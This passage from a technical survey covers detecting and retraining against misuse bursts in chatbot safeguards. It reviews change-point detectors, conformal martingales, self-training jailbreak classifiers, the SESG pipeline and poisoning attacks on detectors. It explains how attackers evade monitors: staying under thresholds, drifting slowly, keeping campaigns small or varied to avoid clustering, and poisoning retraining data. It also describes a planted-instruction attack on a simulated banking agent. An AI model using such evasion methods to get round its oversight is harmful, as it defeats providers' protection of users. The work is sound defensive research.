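where $g$ is the normal distribution of the measurements and $f$ their distribution during a burst. For bell-shaped noise and a rise of 1, this works out as $x_i - 0.5$, so $k = 0.5$ is not an arbitrary choice. If one knows nothing about how long bursts last, the principle leads to the ordinary cumulative sum. If one knows that no burst lasts longer than $M$ hours, it leads to a window-limited version:

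$$V_t = \max_{t-M+1 \,\le\, j \,\le\, t}\; \sum_{i=j}^{t} \ell_i$$

This version sums at most the last $M$ observations, so older noise cannot contribute to an alarm, and the limit can be slightly lower for the same number of false alarms. If the exact duration is known, the test becomes a moving average over that many hours.

They then compared the detectors on bursts of one standard deviation that lasted 5 to 10 observations, with every duration equally likely. The window-limited sum covered the last 10 observations, and the moving averages covered the last 5. The last row of the table is their own variant of the moving average, which can raise an alarm before its first window is full. The columns give the chance of a false alarm within 10 observations.

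| Bursts caught before they end | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 74% | 37% | 3% |
| Window-limited cumulative sum | 74% | 40% | 6% |
| Moving average | 73% | 38% | 5% |
| Moving average, adjusted start | 77% | 42% | 6% |

With hourly counts, the columns correspond to a false alarm about every four days, every six weeks and every eleven years. Knowing how long bursts last improves detection by only a few percentage points at the false-alarm rates a provider is likely to choose. How long the burst actually lasts matters more. When Sokolov and colleagues used bursts of 7 to 15 observations, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in 15 observations, all four detectors caught between 56% and 58% of the bursts. The size of the burst also matters, and one standard deviation is a small burst.

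*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) derives the optimal detector for bursts that have the same chance $\varrho$ of ending at every step. This detector is a cumulative sum that subtracts slightly more at each step than the usual one. For bursts that last 10 steps on average and raise the measurements by 1, it subtracts about 0.6 instead of 0.5. A detector for short bursts should therefore discount old evidence faster, but apparently not by much.

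The moving average is nearly as good as the optimal rule, as they say, but only for the shorter bursts. With a rise of 2 and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 20 steps, it caught 35% of bursts that lasted 5 steps on average, against 37% for the optimal rule. When bursts averaged 20 steps, it caught 64%, against 78%. However, the moving average doesn't require guessing the size of the rise, and it did better than the supposedly optimal rule when every burst lasted equally long. A provider that doesn't know what the next campaign will look like could reasonably run moving averages over a few different windows and accept the extra false alarms.

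### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

All these false alarm rates depend on knowing the distribution of normal traffic. An ordinary statistical test can work without that knowledge, but it controls errors only if the analyst checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated sequences of up to 1,000 coin flips and computed a lower bound on the probability of heads, with a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound stayed within that rate when they checked it once per sequence, but its error rate soon rose well above 10% when they checked it after every flip, as constant monitoring requires. The usual corrections for repeated testing restored the permitted error rate but made the bound much looser, so real changes would take longer to detect.

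The alternative is easiest to understand as gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each measurement before it arrives, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In unchanged traffic, no strategy makes money on average. Mathematicians call the gambler's fortune $M_t$ a martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever gets large:

$$P(\,\text{there is a time } t \text{ with } M_t \ge c\,) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

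If the alarm goes off at 100 dollars, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the whole life of the system, no matter how often anyone checks. The same inequality holds for any e-process, a more general running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop.

Conformal martingales apply the idea when nobody knows what normal traffic looks like. The gambler bets on conformal p-values, which rank each new example among the earlier ones, as in the threshold rule of the previous section. As long as the order of the examples carries no information, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the bet

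$$h_\varepsilon(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

and multiply the gambler's fortune by $h_\varepsilon(p)$ after every example. With $\varepsilon = -1$ the gambler profits from small p-values, meaning unusual examples, but by a factor of at most 1.5 each time. Even an unbroken run of the strangest possible examples therefore needs 12 steps to turn one dollar into 100. A bolder bet would be faster but would lose more in normal traffic.

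Those losses are a problem after a long quiet period, because a gambler who is down to ten cents needs much more evidence to reach 100 dollars. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure deals with this by starting a new gambler with one dollar at every step and raising an alarm when their combined fortune reaches $c$. This gives a weaker guarantee, that false alarms will happen, but on average no sooner than after $c$ examples. The weaker guarantee is probably more useful for a service that runs for years, since a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1% makes the detector slow and few operators need that much caution.

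### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

Conformal martingales test whether anything has changed, and in a deployed chatbot something always has, so a valid alarm can still be useless. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested these martingales in simulations where they knew which changes did harm. A classifier separated two overlapping groups using the best possible rule for data in which 25% of examples come from group 1. They then changed that share in several ways and ran each case 50 times.

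In one case the share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, by five points after every 75 examples, which barely hurt the classifier. In another it rose at the same pace from 50% to 85%, which hurt the classifier a lot. The martingales gave similar results in both cases and often raised no alarm. They reliably caught only a sharper drift, from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points. That drift was also more than twice as large, so the simulations don't separate the effects of speed and size.

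When a harmful shift was present from the first example, the martingales didn't grow, because every example resembled the others. Only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that began after 100 normal examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas also warn that the evidence can later shrink as the changed traffic becomes the new normal. This suggests that a conformal martingale used as a safeguard must start from clean traffic, and that staff should record its peaks.

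Their own proposal is to test directly for harm. The system raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment, $U$ is an upper bound on the error rate in the original test data, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The bound $L_t$ stays valid however often one looks, and also while the data keep drifting. In a simulation where the share of group 1 rose in steps from 25% to 85%, this test consistently caught the harmful increase. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently did enough damage to trigger an alarm.

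This test suits slow drift much better than bursts, because $L_t$ refers to an average over the whole period. Suppose a safeguard has had an error rate of 5% for ninety days, and a new jailbreak raises it to 50% for one day. The average since deployment rises from 5% to 5.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, which Podkopaev and Ramdas used in several experiments, the test would not raise an alarm. A provider could restart the test every day, but each new test would then have at most one day's evidence.

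WATCH keeps the martingales and tries to stop them from reacting to harmless change. It runs two at once. One looks only at the inputs, which for a safeguard would be the requests. When it detects a shift there, the system trains a small model to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become:

$$\hat w(x) \approx \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is now}}{\text{how common } x \text{ was before}}$$

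The system then weights each old example in proportion to $\hat w(x)$ when it computes new p-values. In the chemistry students' case, old chemistry questions would count for more, so the comparison is with the kind of traffic that now arrives. The main martingale bets on the reweighted p-values. If the new mix of inputs explains the change, these p-values stay evenly spread and there is no alarm. If the classifier now makes mistakes on inputs it used to handle, or if the new inputs are unlike anything in the old data, reweighting can't make the p-values evenly spread and the martingale grows. The two martingales together also give a rough diagnosis. An alarm from the main one alone suggests that the right answers have changed, while alarms from both suggest that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct.

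Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on image collections and on tables of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. In the medical data, the standard martingale raised an alarm over a harmless shift in who was sampled, while WATCH adapted and raised none. With brightened photographs, WATCH ignored the mildest change, reacted to a medium one without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm at the strongest. When the right answers changed, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 examples to raise an alarm, against 537 to 803 for the comparable test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The standard martingale was just as fast as WATCH, so adapting avoids unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection. A later version of the paper added a missing condition to the theory, which Prinster and colleagues say does not affect the practical results.

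Neither method is ready to monitor a chatbot's traffic as it stands, because both need the true label of each example, or at least of a sample. If a provider has people label 5,000 random requests a day, 116 labels take just over half an hour. But if attacks make up 1% of traffic, those 116 requests contain about one attack. To be useful against a burst, the labelled sample would have to be weighted heavily towards suspicious requests, and then it would no longer represent the traffic.

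### How much harm an attacker can do before the alarm

The discussion so far covers changes that don't depend on the detector. An attacker who knows the rule can try to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves a limit on how much this can achieve.

Suppose a system will carry out up to $H$ tasks. Each either ends in a harmful event or doesn't, and in normal operation the chance of harm per task is at most $p_0$. After $t$ tasks with $K_t$ harmful events, the monitor computes

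$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(\frac{r_j}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t}$$

This is the average fortune of $H$ gamblers, each of whom bets on a different harm rate $r_j$ between $p_0$ and 1. The system shuts down for good when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false shutdown is at most $\alpha$. Singh's Proposition 1 adds that, for $H \ge 8$, the number of harmful events up to the shutdown or the last task exceeds $p_0$ times the number of tasks by at most

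$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\log\frac{H}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1$$

This holds for every strategy, even if the attacker can see $M_t$ at all times. With 10,000 tasks, a normal harm rate of 10% and $\alpha = 5\%$, an attacker can add at most 270 harmful events to the 1,000 expected anyway. With a hundred times as many tasks, the limit is only about eleven times as high.

This works because the monitor bets on a range of harm rates. A monitor that bets on a single rate can miss patient attackers. If it bets that attacks raise the rate from 10% to 50%, any steady rate below about 27% lowers its evidence on average. An attacker who holds the rate at 25% will often never trigger it, and the extra harm grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Such an attacker deliberately exploits the same weakness that the cumulative sum has with rises smaller than $k$, and a safeguard built only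 for sudden attacks would share it.

Singh also ran the monitors against an attacker who knew the exact rule and saw the current value of $M_t$. The attacker planted instructions in material that a simulated banking agent read. This threat differs from a user asking for something harmful, but the mathematics requires only that each outcome be either harmful or not. Without monitoring, there were 12 security violations per 24 tasks. The monitor with many bets cut this to 3.8, and one with a single bet cut it to 4.7. Neither raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the improvement came from shutting the agent down, since the agent completed only about 12 of its 24 tasks. Per completed task, violations fell from 50% to about 31%.

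The formula gives only a weak guarantee when misuse is rare. If the normal harm rate is one in ten thousand, the limit for 10,000 tasks is about 3,500 extra harmful events, when only one harmful event would normally be expected. The monitor may do far better in practice, but the proposition doesn't show it. The proposition also holds only if somebody reliably knows whether each outcome was harmful and an alarm permanently ends the service. A provider can close an account for good, but can hardly do that with a public chatbot. If the provider sets $p_0$ above the true rate to leave room for harmless drift, an attacker can raise the harm rate as far as $p_0$ without ever producing evidence of an attack.

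### Drift too slow to notice

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, looked for the speed at which drift becomes noticeable. The experiment used four walking robots in a physics simulator, not chatbots. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a slowly growing error to the robots' velocity readings. A separate model predicted each next reading, and detectors measured how wrong its predictions were. One detector used an exponentially weighted average.

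In every case, the detection rate went from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. Stricter detector settings moved that range towards faster drift, in one robot by about a factor of ten, but never removed it. The drift ran for at most 700 steps, so the detectors might have caught some of the missed drift in longer runs. They missed drift that swung back and forth at every strength Hong tried. One robot usually fell over before any detector had enough data. At one medium drift speed, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50. That robot was unstable to begin with and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

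Hong's detectors compared each reading with a fixed record from before the drift. A safeguard that updates its baseline lets a patient attacker do more without being noticed. Suppose a provider compares flag counts with the average of the previous 28 days, much as an adaptive threshold follows recent scores. On the example service, an attacker could raise the daily total by about one flag each day for a year. This would never push the hourly count more than about a tenth of a standard deviation above the 28-day average. By the end of the year, flags would have risen from 1,095 to about 1,500 a day and attacks from 100 to about 540. The cumulative sum would raise an alarm about every 17 days instead of every 39, and staff could easily attribute the extra alarms to chance.

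The same cumulative sum would very likely catch this within three months if it used a fixed average from before the campaign. But a fixed average would also set off alarms at the start of every university term, and each time somebody would have to decide whether to accept the new level as normal.

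## Retraining on recent traffic, and how it can be misled

Moving a threshold or raising an alarm doesn't change the classifier itself. If the classifier scores a jailbreak in an invented cipher no higher than a request for a recipe, no threshold can separate the two, and the provider needs to retrain the classifier to rank them differently. The new training examples need labels, but paying people to label everything costs too much, so providers look for ways to have the existing system label most of the examples. How they do this determines how much attackers can influence the next version.

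### Letting the classifier label its own examples

Self-training means retraining a classifier on labels that it assigned itself. Piet and colleagues tried this with a detector built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. People labelled the first month of data. From then on, each week's classifier $f_w$ labelled that week's prompts, and the next classifier learned from those labels together with all the earlier ones:

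$$D_{w+1} = D_w \cup \{(x, f_w(x)) : x \text{ arrived in week } w\}, \qquad f_{w+1} = \text{train}(D_{w+1})$$

The fixed detector described earlier, whose misses grew from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, was trained once on the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the self-trained detector caught 99.7%. Retraining every week on human labels also gave 99.7%, so paying for labels brought no improvement. In the last month of data, monthly self-training did as well as weekly.

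This depended on people labelling enough data at the start. When they labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how much it caught at higher false positive rates.

| Labelled at the start | Later retraining | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
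| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With one week of labels, self-training helped at the stricter setting and slightly hurt at the looser one. Piet and colleagues ran each variant only once, so a difference of half a point may be noise. The gap between training on human labels and training on the detector's own labels is less likely to be noise.

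Attempts to save money had similar effects. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at 1% false positives, about the same as never retraining. A cheaper version, which trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model, caught 96.4% without retraining and 95.6% with self-training. It caught 99.9% when retrained with human labels, so the poor result from self-training came from its own incorrect labels rather than an inability to learn.

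### Why this works only while attacks change slowly

Self-training works if this week's jailbreaks look enough like last week's for the old classifier to label them correctly. Training on these new examples then helps the classifier recognize next week's variations. Piet and colleagues found that the fixed detector's confidence on jailbreaks fell only gradually over the ten months, which left time for retraining.

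A sudden new technique undermines self-training at the first step, when the detector labels the traffic. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on prompts from two automated attack methods that do not appear in their dataset. It flagged 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other. They did not retrain the detector on these prompts, but doing so would probably make it worse at catching the technique. If a thousand such prompts arrived in one week, the detector would label about 100 as jailbreaks and 900 as harmless, and the next version would train on those labels. Even with correct labels, a weekly update would come too late for a burst that lasts an afternoon.

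The dataset is also less demanding than real traffic. Most of its jailbreaks come from the voting website JailbreakChat. Piet and colleagues used old snapshots of the site to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried. They drew ten a day, choosing each either by its total votes, as a novice might, or by how fast its votes were rising, as someone following the latest tricks might. Individual jailbreaks therefore spread and fade, but the daily total hardly changes, and no day has a hundred times the usual number of attacks. The 3,000 prompts use only 76 different jailbreaks, each repeated about 40 times on average with a different harmful question.

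The data are from 2023, and the attackers were not trying to evade this detector. The jailbreaks come from websites and forums, most of the harmful questions from research datasets, and the harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with a public chatbot. A classifier can tell attacks from harmless requests by differences in style between these sources, which would not exist within one provider's traffic. This probably inflates every detector's results, so the finding that retraining helps is better supported than the 99.7% figure.

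### Recognizing a technique by its effect

Piet and colleagues expected completely new techniques to defeat self-training, so they designed a second system, active monitoring, to detect them. It tests whether a prompt makes a model answer questions that it should refuse, rather than looking for familiar wording.

The system first checks the main model's answer and continues only if it looks harmful. A language model then separates the harmful question from the text around it. The system puts ten other harmful questions into that text, sends the results to a small test model, and counts how many different kinds of harm appear in the answers. If there are five or more, it treats the prompt as a universal jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful answers matters because a long prompt can lead the model to ignore the new question and repeat its first answer ten times.

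At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, so it did worse than self-training on familiar attacks. It did much better on the two automated methods, catching 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. Its performance also stayed level over the ten months, because it doesn't learn from past jailbreaks, which can go out of date.

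This system can't prevent the first harmful answer, because it needs one to start from. It also misses jailbreaks that work for only one question. A false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic retraining, so Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to find leads for human analysts. It caught about 43% of the jailbreaks that self-training had missed. A provider that used it this way would still need to turn an analyst's discovery into a new classifier quickly.

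### From thirty examples to a new guardrail

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a route. Its system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), updates a safeguard classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies sells to businesses. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor, and the results come from its own product. The first version in the study went into service on 30 March 2026.

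The system looks for harmful subjects that the classifier never learned about. It converts each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the ten closest training examples, $N(x)$, and averages their distances:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

A high score means the training data contain nothing very similar to this conversation. The system scores every training example against the others and uses the 99th percentile of those scores as the cutoff. On a service with a million requests a day, about 10,000 would exceed the cutoff even if traffic looked exactly like the training data. The system therefore groups the unusual conversations by similarity and passes on only groups of at least 30.

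Security staff then decide whether a group is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. The chemistry students who arrive at the start of term might well form such a group. Staff would review it, whereas an adaptive threshold would adjust to it automatically. Once the classifier has learned a new subject, the system recalculates the cutoff so that the subject no longer counts as unusual.

Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques because the techniques vary so widely. Instead, staff collect them from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums, and write a description of each with at least 30 examples. So when a burst of misuse begins with a new technique, the system depends on somebody noticing it.

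After confirmation, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new technique, the system identifies how the disguise changes a request and applies the same changes to requests that are already labelled. The harmless half includes ordinary requests in the same disguise, so that the classifier does not learn to block the disguise itself. For a new subject, the harmless examples all closely resemble the harmful ones, such as a warning about gambling when the harmful example is advice on how to bet.

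Other checks then remove examples with wrong labels or poor coverage. The current classifier judges each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the classifier got wrong at least once or judged with an average confidence of 0.8 or less, and only some of the rest. This leaves 50% to 70% of the batch. The system then trains a fresh copy of the underlying model on these examples and those kept from earlier rounds, so staff can discard a bad round without it affecting the next version.

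Whether a new version goes live depends on its F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of harmless requests flagged. A version must score at least 95% on the new threat and may lose at most five percentage points on any earlier one. A version that comes close goes through a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions and penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms. If a version scores below 90%, the system generates new data. After a second failure, staff take over.

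A round of retraining takes about 16 hours: two for staff to prepare the evidence, five for writing examples, three for checking them and six for training. Reinforcement learning adds about eight hours when needed. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours to do the same work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages too.

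Ming and colleagues report six of these rounds in detail. Each raised the classifier's score on the threat it targeted to above 95%, in one case from 22% to 99%, and barely changed scores on general safety tests. The final version also scored between 92% and 97% on three published attacks that the team had reproduced separately, so the classifier had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples.

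But retraining the classifier on one technique helped little with the next. On requests disguised with mathematical symbols, the original classifier scored 58%. It scored 69% after five rounds of retraining on other threats, and 97% after a round on this technique. Even with frequent retraining, then, attackers using a new technique would have most of the advantage at the start of a burst.

The detailed results also show that a system can miss misuse if it adapts only to requests that look strange. Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when its detector finds unusual inputs. False claims about which country owns a territory look like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged them and AdaptiveGuard stayed at 19%. It would also have missed a slow rise in such requests, however long it lasted.

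### What happens before thirty cases have gathered

The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm the threat. They don't include the time it takes to collect 30 examples, which depends mostly on how busy the attackers are.

In a burst of 10,000 attacks a day, 30 arrive in just over four minutes. Even if only one in a hundred passed the novelty cut, the group would be complete in about seven hours. Most of the delay in a large burst therefore comes from confirmation and retraining, rather than from reaching the minimum of 30. At one attack a day, the group takes a month to form, and the classifier may let through every request in the meantime. If five friends each try a new trick five times and then stop, their 25 requests are too few to form a group.

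So the minimum protects less well against small, careful campaigns than against crowds, and the small campaigns may be more dangerous. Anthropic estimates that a non-expert would need dozens of answers to make a biological weapon, which is uncomfortably close to 30. An attacker could therefore get much of what they need before anyone at the provider looks at the requests. They could delay that review further by varying the subject and wording enough to keep the requests from being grouped together.

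Lowering the minimum to five would help, but 10,000 unusual requests a day presumably contain many more chance groups of five than of 30, and staff would have to look at them all. A provider might reasonably use a lower minimum only for subjects where a few answers could do serious harm.

Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the slow human confirmation step at the start because it makes the system harder to poison, though they report no test of this. The system should also be harder to poison because it uses examples from the traffic only as patterns for new training data. It writes about 4,000 new examples whether the attackers sent 30 requests or 30,000, while self-training would add all 30,000 to the training set.

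### How far poisoned traffic can move a detector

Poisoning means feeding a safeguard inputs chosen to make its next update worse. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much damage this can do to one simple detector. They focused on attacks on computer networks, but the detector works on anything that can be represented as a point in space, including the numbers $\phi(x)$ above.

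The detector keeps a centre $c$, the average of the recent traffic that it accepted, and flags any request further than a radius $r$ from it. After accepting a request $x$, it moves the centre slightly:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The number $n$ is the length of its memory. A large $n$ makes the detector slow to follow changes in traffic.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a request that lies just outside the circle. The best strategy is to send requests that lie just inside it, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts each one and moves its centre by $r/n$. Then the attacker sends the next one a little further out. If the attacker controls all the traffic, the centre has moved by

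$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii after $i$ requests. With a memory of 10,000 requests, it takes 10,000 poisoned ones to move the centre by a full radius, and 30,000 to move it by three.

If the detector never forgets, each new request counts for less than the one before, and the centre moves by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, where $n$ is now the number of requests it started with. Moving the centre by three radii then takes about 191,000 poisoned requests instead of 30,000. But the detector becomes very slow to follow harmless drift, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

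Real attackers share the traffic with everybody else, and this changes the result completely. If a fraction $\nu$ of the traffic comes from the attacker, the expected movement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] = (1 - c_i)\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}, \qquad c_i = \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i$$

As $i$ grows, $c_i$ shrinks to zero and the movement approaches $\nu/(1-\nu)$, which it never exceeds however long the attacker continues. This is because harmless requests pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. On average, each request in the stream lets the attacker push the centre by $\nu/n$, while harmless traffic pulls it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two cancel when $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii, and would need half the traffic to move it by one radius.

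Kloft and Laskov checked this on web requests recorded at a German research institute, using 20 known types of web server attack. All of the attacks lay fairly close to the boundary, 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside it. To hide one, an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15% of the traffic. For an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, the simulated poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so the formula is accurate as well as conservative.

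By the same formula, an attacker who supplies half of all traffic for a tenth as long as the detector's memory moves the centre by about 0.05 radii. An attacker who supplies a steady 5% of traffic could move it roughly that far by continuing forever. A longer memory therefore reduces the effect of a burst of a given length, but it doesn't change how far the steady attacker can eventually move the centre.

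These numbers are encouraging for a large public service. In the running example, 10,000 attacks a day among a million harmless requests are about 1% of traffic and would move the centre by at most 0.01 radii. However, a provider may keep separate detectors for different languages or topics, since a burst stands out more clearly in a small stream. Splitting the traffic this way makes each detector easier to poison. If the provider divided the million requests into 50 equal streams and all the attacks went to one, they would make up a third of that stream and could move its centre by half a radius.

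This analysis does not apply to a large neural classifier, which has no single centre and can change its behaviour on one kind of request without changing it on others. The analysis also assumes that harmless traffic stays centred on the same point. If harmless traffic is drifting, an attacker who pushes in the same direction meets less resistance.

### Why freezing updates limits the damage

The limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ holds only while harmless requests keep pulling the centre back. Once the centre has moved, some of these requests fall outside the circle, and a detector that learns only from accepted traffic is not trained on them. The pull then weakens, and the attacker can move the centre faster.

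Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false positive rate, since rejected harmless requests are exactly what it counts. If the rate rises above a limit $\alpha$, the system goes back to an earlier, safe version and temporarily stops updating. This restores a ceiling on the expected movement:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

The table gives the ceiling in radii. In the first column the detector learns from all harmless requests, even those it would flag.

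| Attacker's share of traffic | Learns from all harmless requests | Freezes at 0.5% false positives | Freezes at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.207 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

A tight limit on false positives brings the ceiling almost back to where it was. The choice of limit matters most against attackers with a small share of the traffic. An attacker with 1% of the traffic has a ceiling more than twice as high if the provider tolerates 2.5% false positives instead of 0.5%. On the web data, where the normal false positive rate was 0.1%, Kloft and Laskov found 0.5% a reasonable limit, high enough that small disturbances would not trigger it.

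The system has to measure the false positive rate before it learns from new traffic, because measuring it afterwards is too late to prevent the damage. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the new data back, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is reliable. This delay does little harm when traffic changes over months, but it prevents the system from learning from a burst on the day it happens. For a chatbot, someone also has to confirm which flagged requests were harmless.

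Freezing has another drawback that their model leaves out, because harmless traffic never changes in it. When the chemistry students arrive, false positives rise with no attacker involved. The system then stops updating just when it needs to adapt, and keeps flagging the students until somebody restarts it. A provider that freezes automatically therefore needs a person who can tell fairly soon whether an attack or a harmless change in traffic caused the freeze. Attackers who know the rule can keep that person busy by triggering freezes on purpose.

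### Poisoning a detector in a water plant

Neural networks are harder to analyse, so the evidence on them comes from experiments. Some of the most relevant experiments involve industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and waterworks. Their detectors learn what normal sensor readings look like and need regular retraining as equipment ages and processes change. An attacker who controls a sensor can send slightly false readings for weeks before the real attack.

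Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests an attack. The system retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm, which forced the attacker to change the readings in small steps. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and its retraining schedule but could falsify only the sensor readings. The plant's controller received the same false values as the detector.

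On artificial wave signals, poisoning worked for small attacks. To hide a change of 0.4 in a signal that ranged from -1 to 1, the attacker needed more poisoned examples than there were normal ones in the training data. The attacker could not hide larger changes without raising an alarm during the poisoning. The number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the amount of normal training data, much as Kloft and Laskov's results would suggest.

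Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. They tried to hide ten attacks with falsified sensor readings and could not hide any at full size. When they made the attacks much smaller, four went undetected. One of these was so small that it raised no alarm even without poisoning, and a lower threshold caught it. The other three failed once the detector also used data from two more related sensors, because the false water level then had to be consistent with pumps and flow meters that the attacker did not control.

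They concluded that such detectors are hard to poison. Their later paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), is less reassuring. It presents the same two ways of generating poison as effective on both artificial and real data, and discusses countermeasures. The papers differ partly in emphasis, since a method that hides only small attacks still works, though whether small attacks matter depends on the plant.

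The later paper also spells out a detail that matters for bursts. The detector compares each reading with its prediction and raises an alarm only if

$$\min_{k = t-W,\dots,t} \lVert \hat y_k - y_k \rVert_\infty > \tau$$

An alarm requires every reading in a window to be wrong by more than the threshold $\tau$. This prevents false alarms from brief, harmless spikes, but an attack shorter than the window never raises an alarm, with or without poisoning. A shorter window would catch it but would also cause more false alarms.

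Pairing a detector for short sequences with one for long sequences could help here, as it does with traffic alarms, and would also force an attacker to find poisoned examples that look normal to both. The 2020 experiments give some reason to expect this to be difficult. Networks that read 100 readings at once accepted poison for changes of up to 0.4, but networks that read short overlapping pieces did not accept it for any significant change at the top of the wave, where most of the useful attacks on the water plant would be. However, Kravchik and Shabtai tested these networks separately, and an attacker who knows about both detectors might find poison that both accept.

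Chatbot providers should be careful about applying this optimistic conclusion to their own safeguards. Kravchik and Shabtai suspect that their detectors were robust because physical data are so tightly structured. For example, water flowing into a tank has to raise the water level. Few rules of this kind connect one user's requests with another's, so a language safeguard has less to check a poisoned example against.

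### When a safeguard learns to block too much

Retraining can also make a safeguard too strict. Before its round of retraining on role-play, Sangfor's classifier caught 97.4% of jailbreaks that used role-play, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play requests. It had in effect learned to treat role-play itself as misuse. A provider that looked only at missed attacks would have seen no reason to retrain, but the new round reduced the false positive rate to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged, at 97.7%.

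The choice of training examples has a large effect on this kind of error. In the round on gambling, the original classifier missed more than half of the harmful requests, so most of its mistakes were on harmful requests. SESG balanced these by keeping more of the easy harmless examples. When Ming and colleagues reversed the proportions, the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.0%, and detection fell slightly. Training only on the difficult examples produced a false positive rate of 8.8% and lowered detection by about nine percentage points.

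An attacker could cause this kind of error on purpose. Suppose a campaign sends thousands of crude attacks that all mention the same hospital, and a self-training classifier labels them all as attacks. The next version may learn that the hospital's name is a sign of danger and start blocking the hospital's nurses. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Kloft and Laskov set aside attacks meant to cause false alarms, so their ceiling covers only attempts to get a harmful request accepted.

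Freezing updates might not help either. If the hospital sends one in every thousand harmless requests and the classifier blocks all of the hospital's, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, well below a limit of 0.5%.

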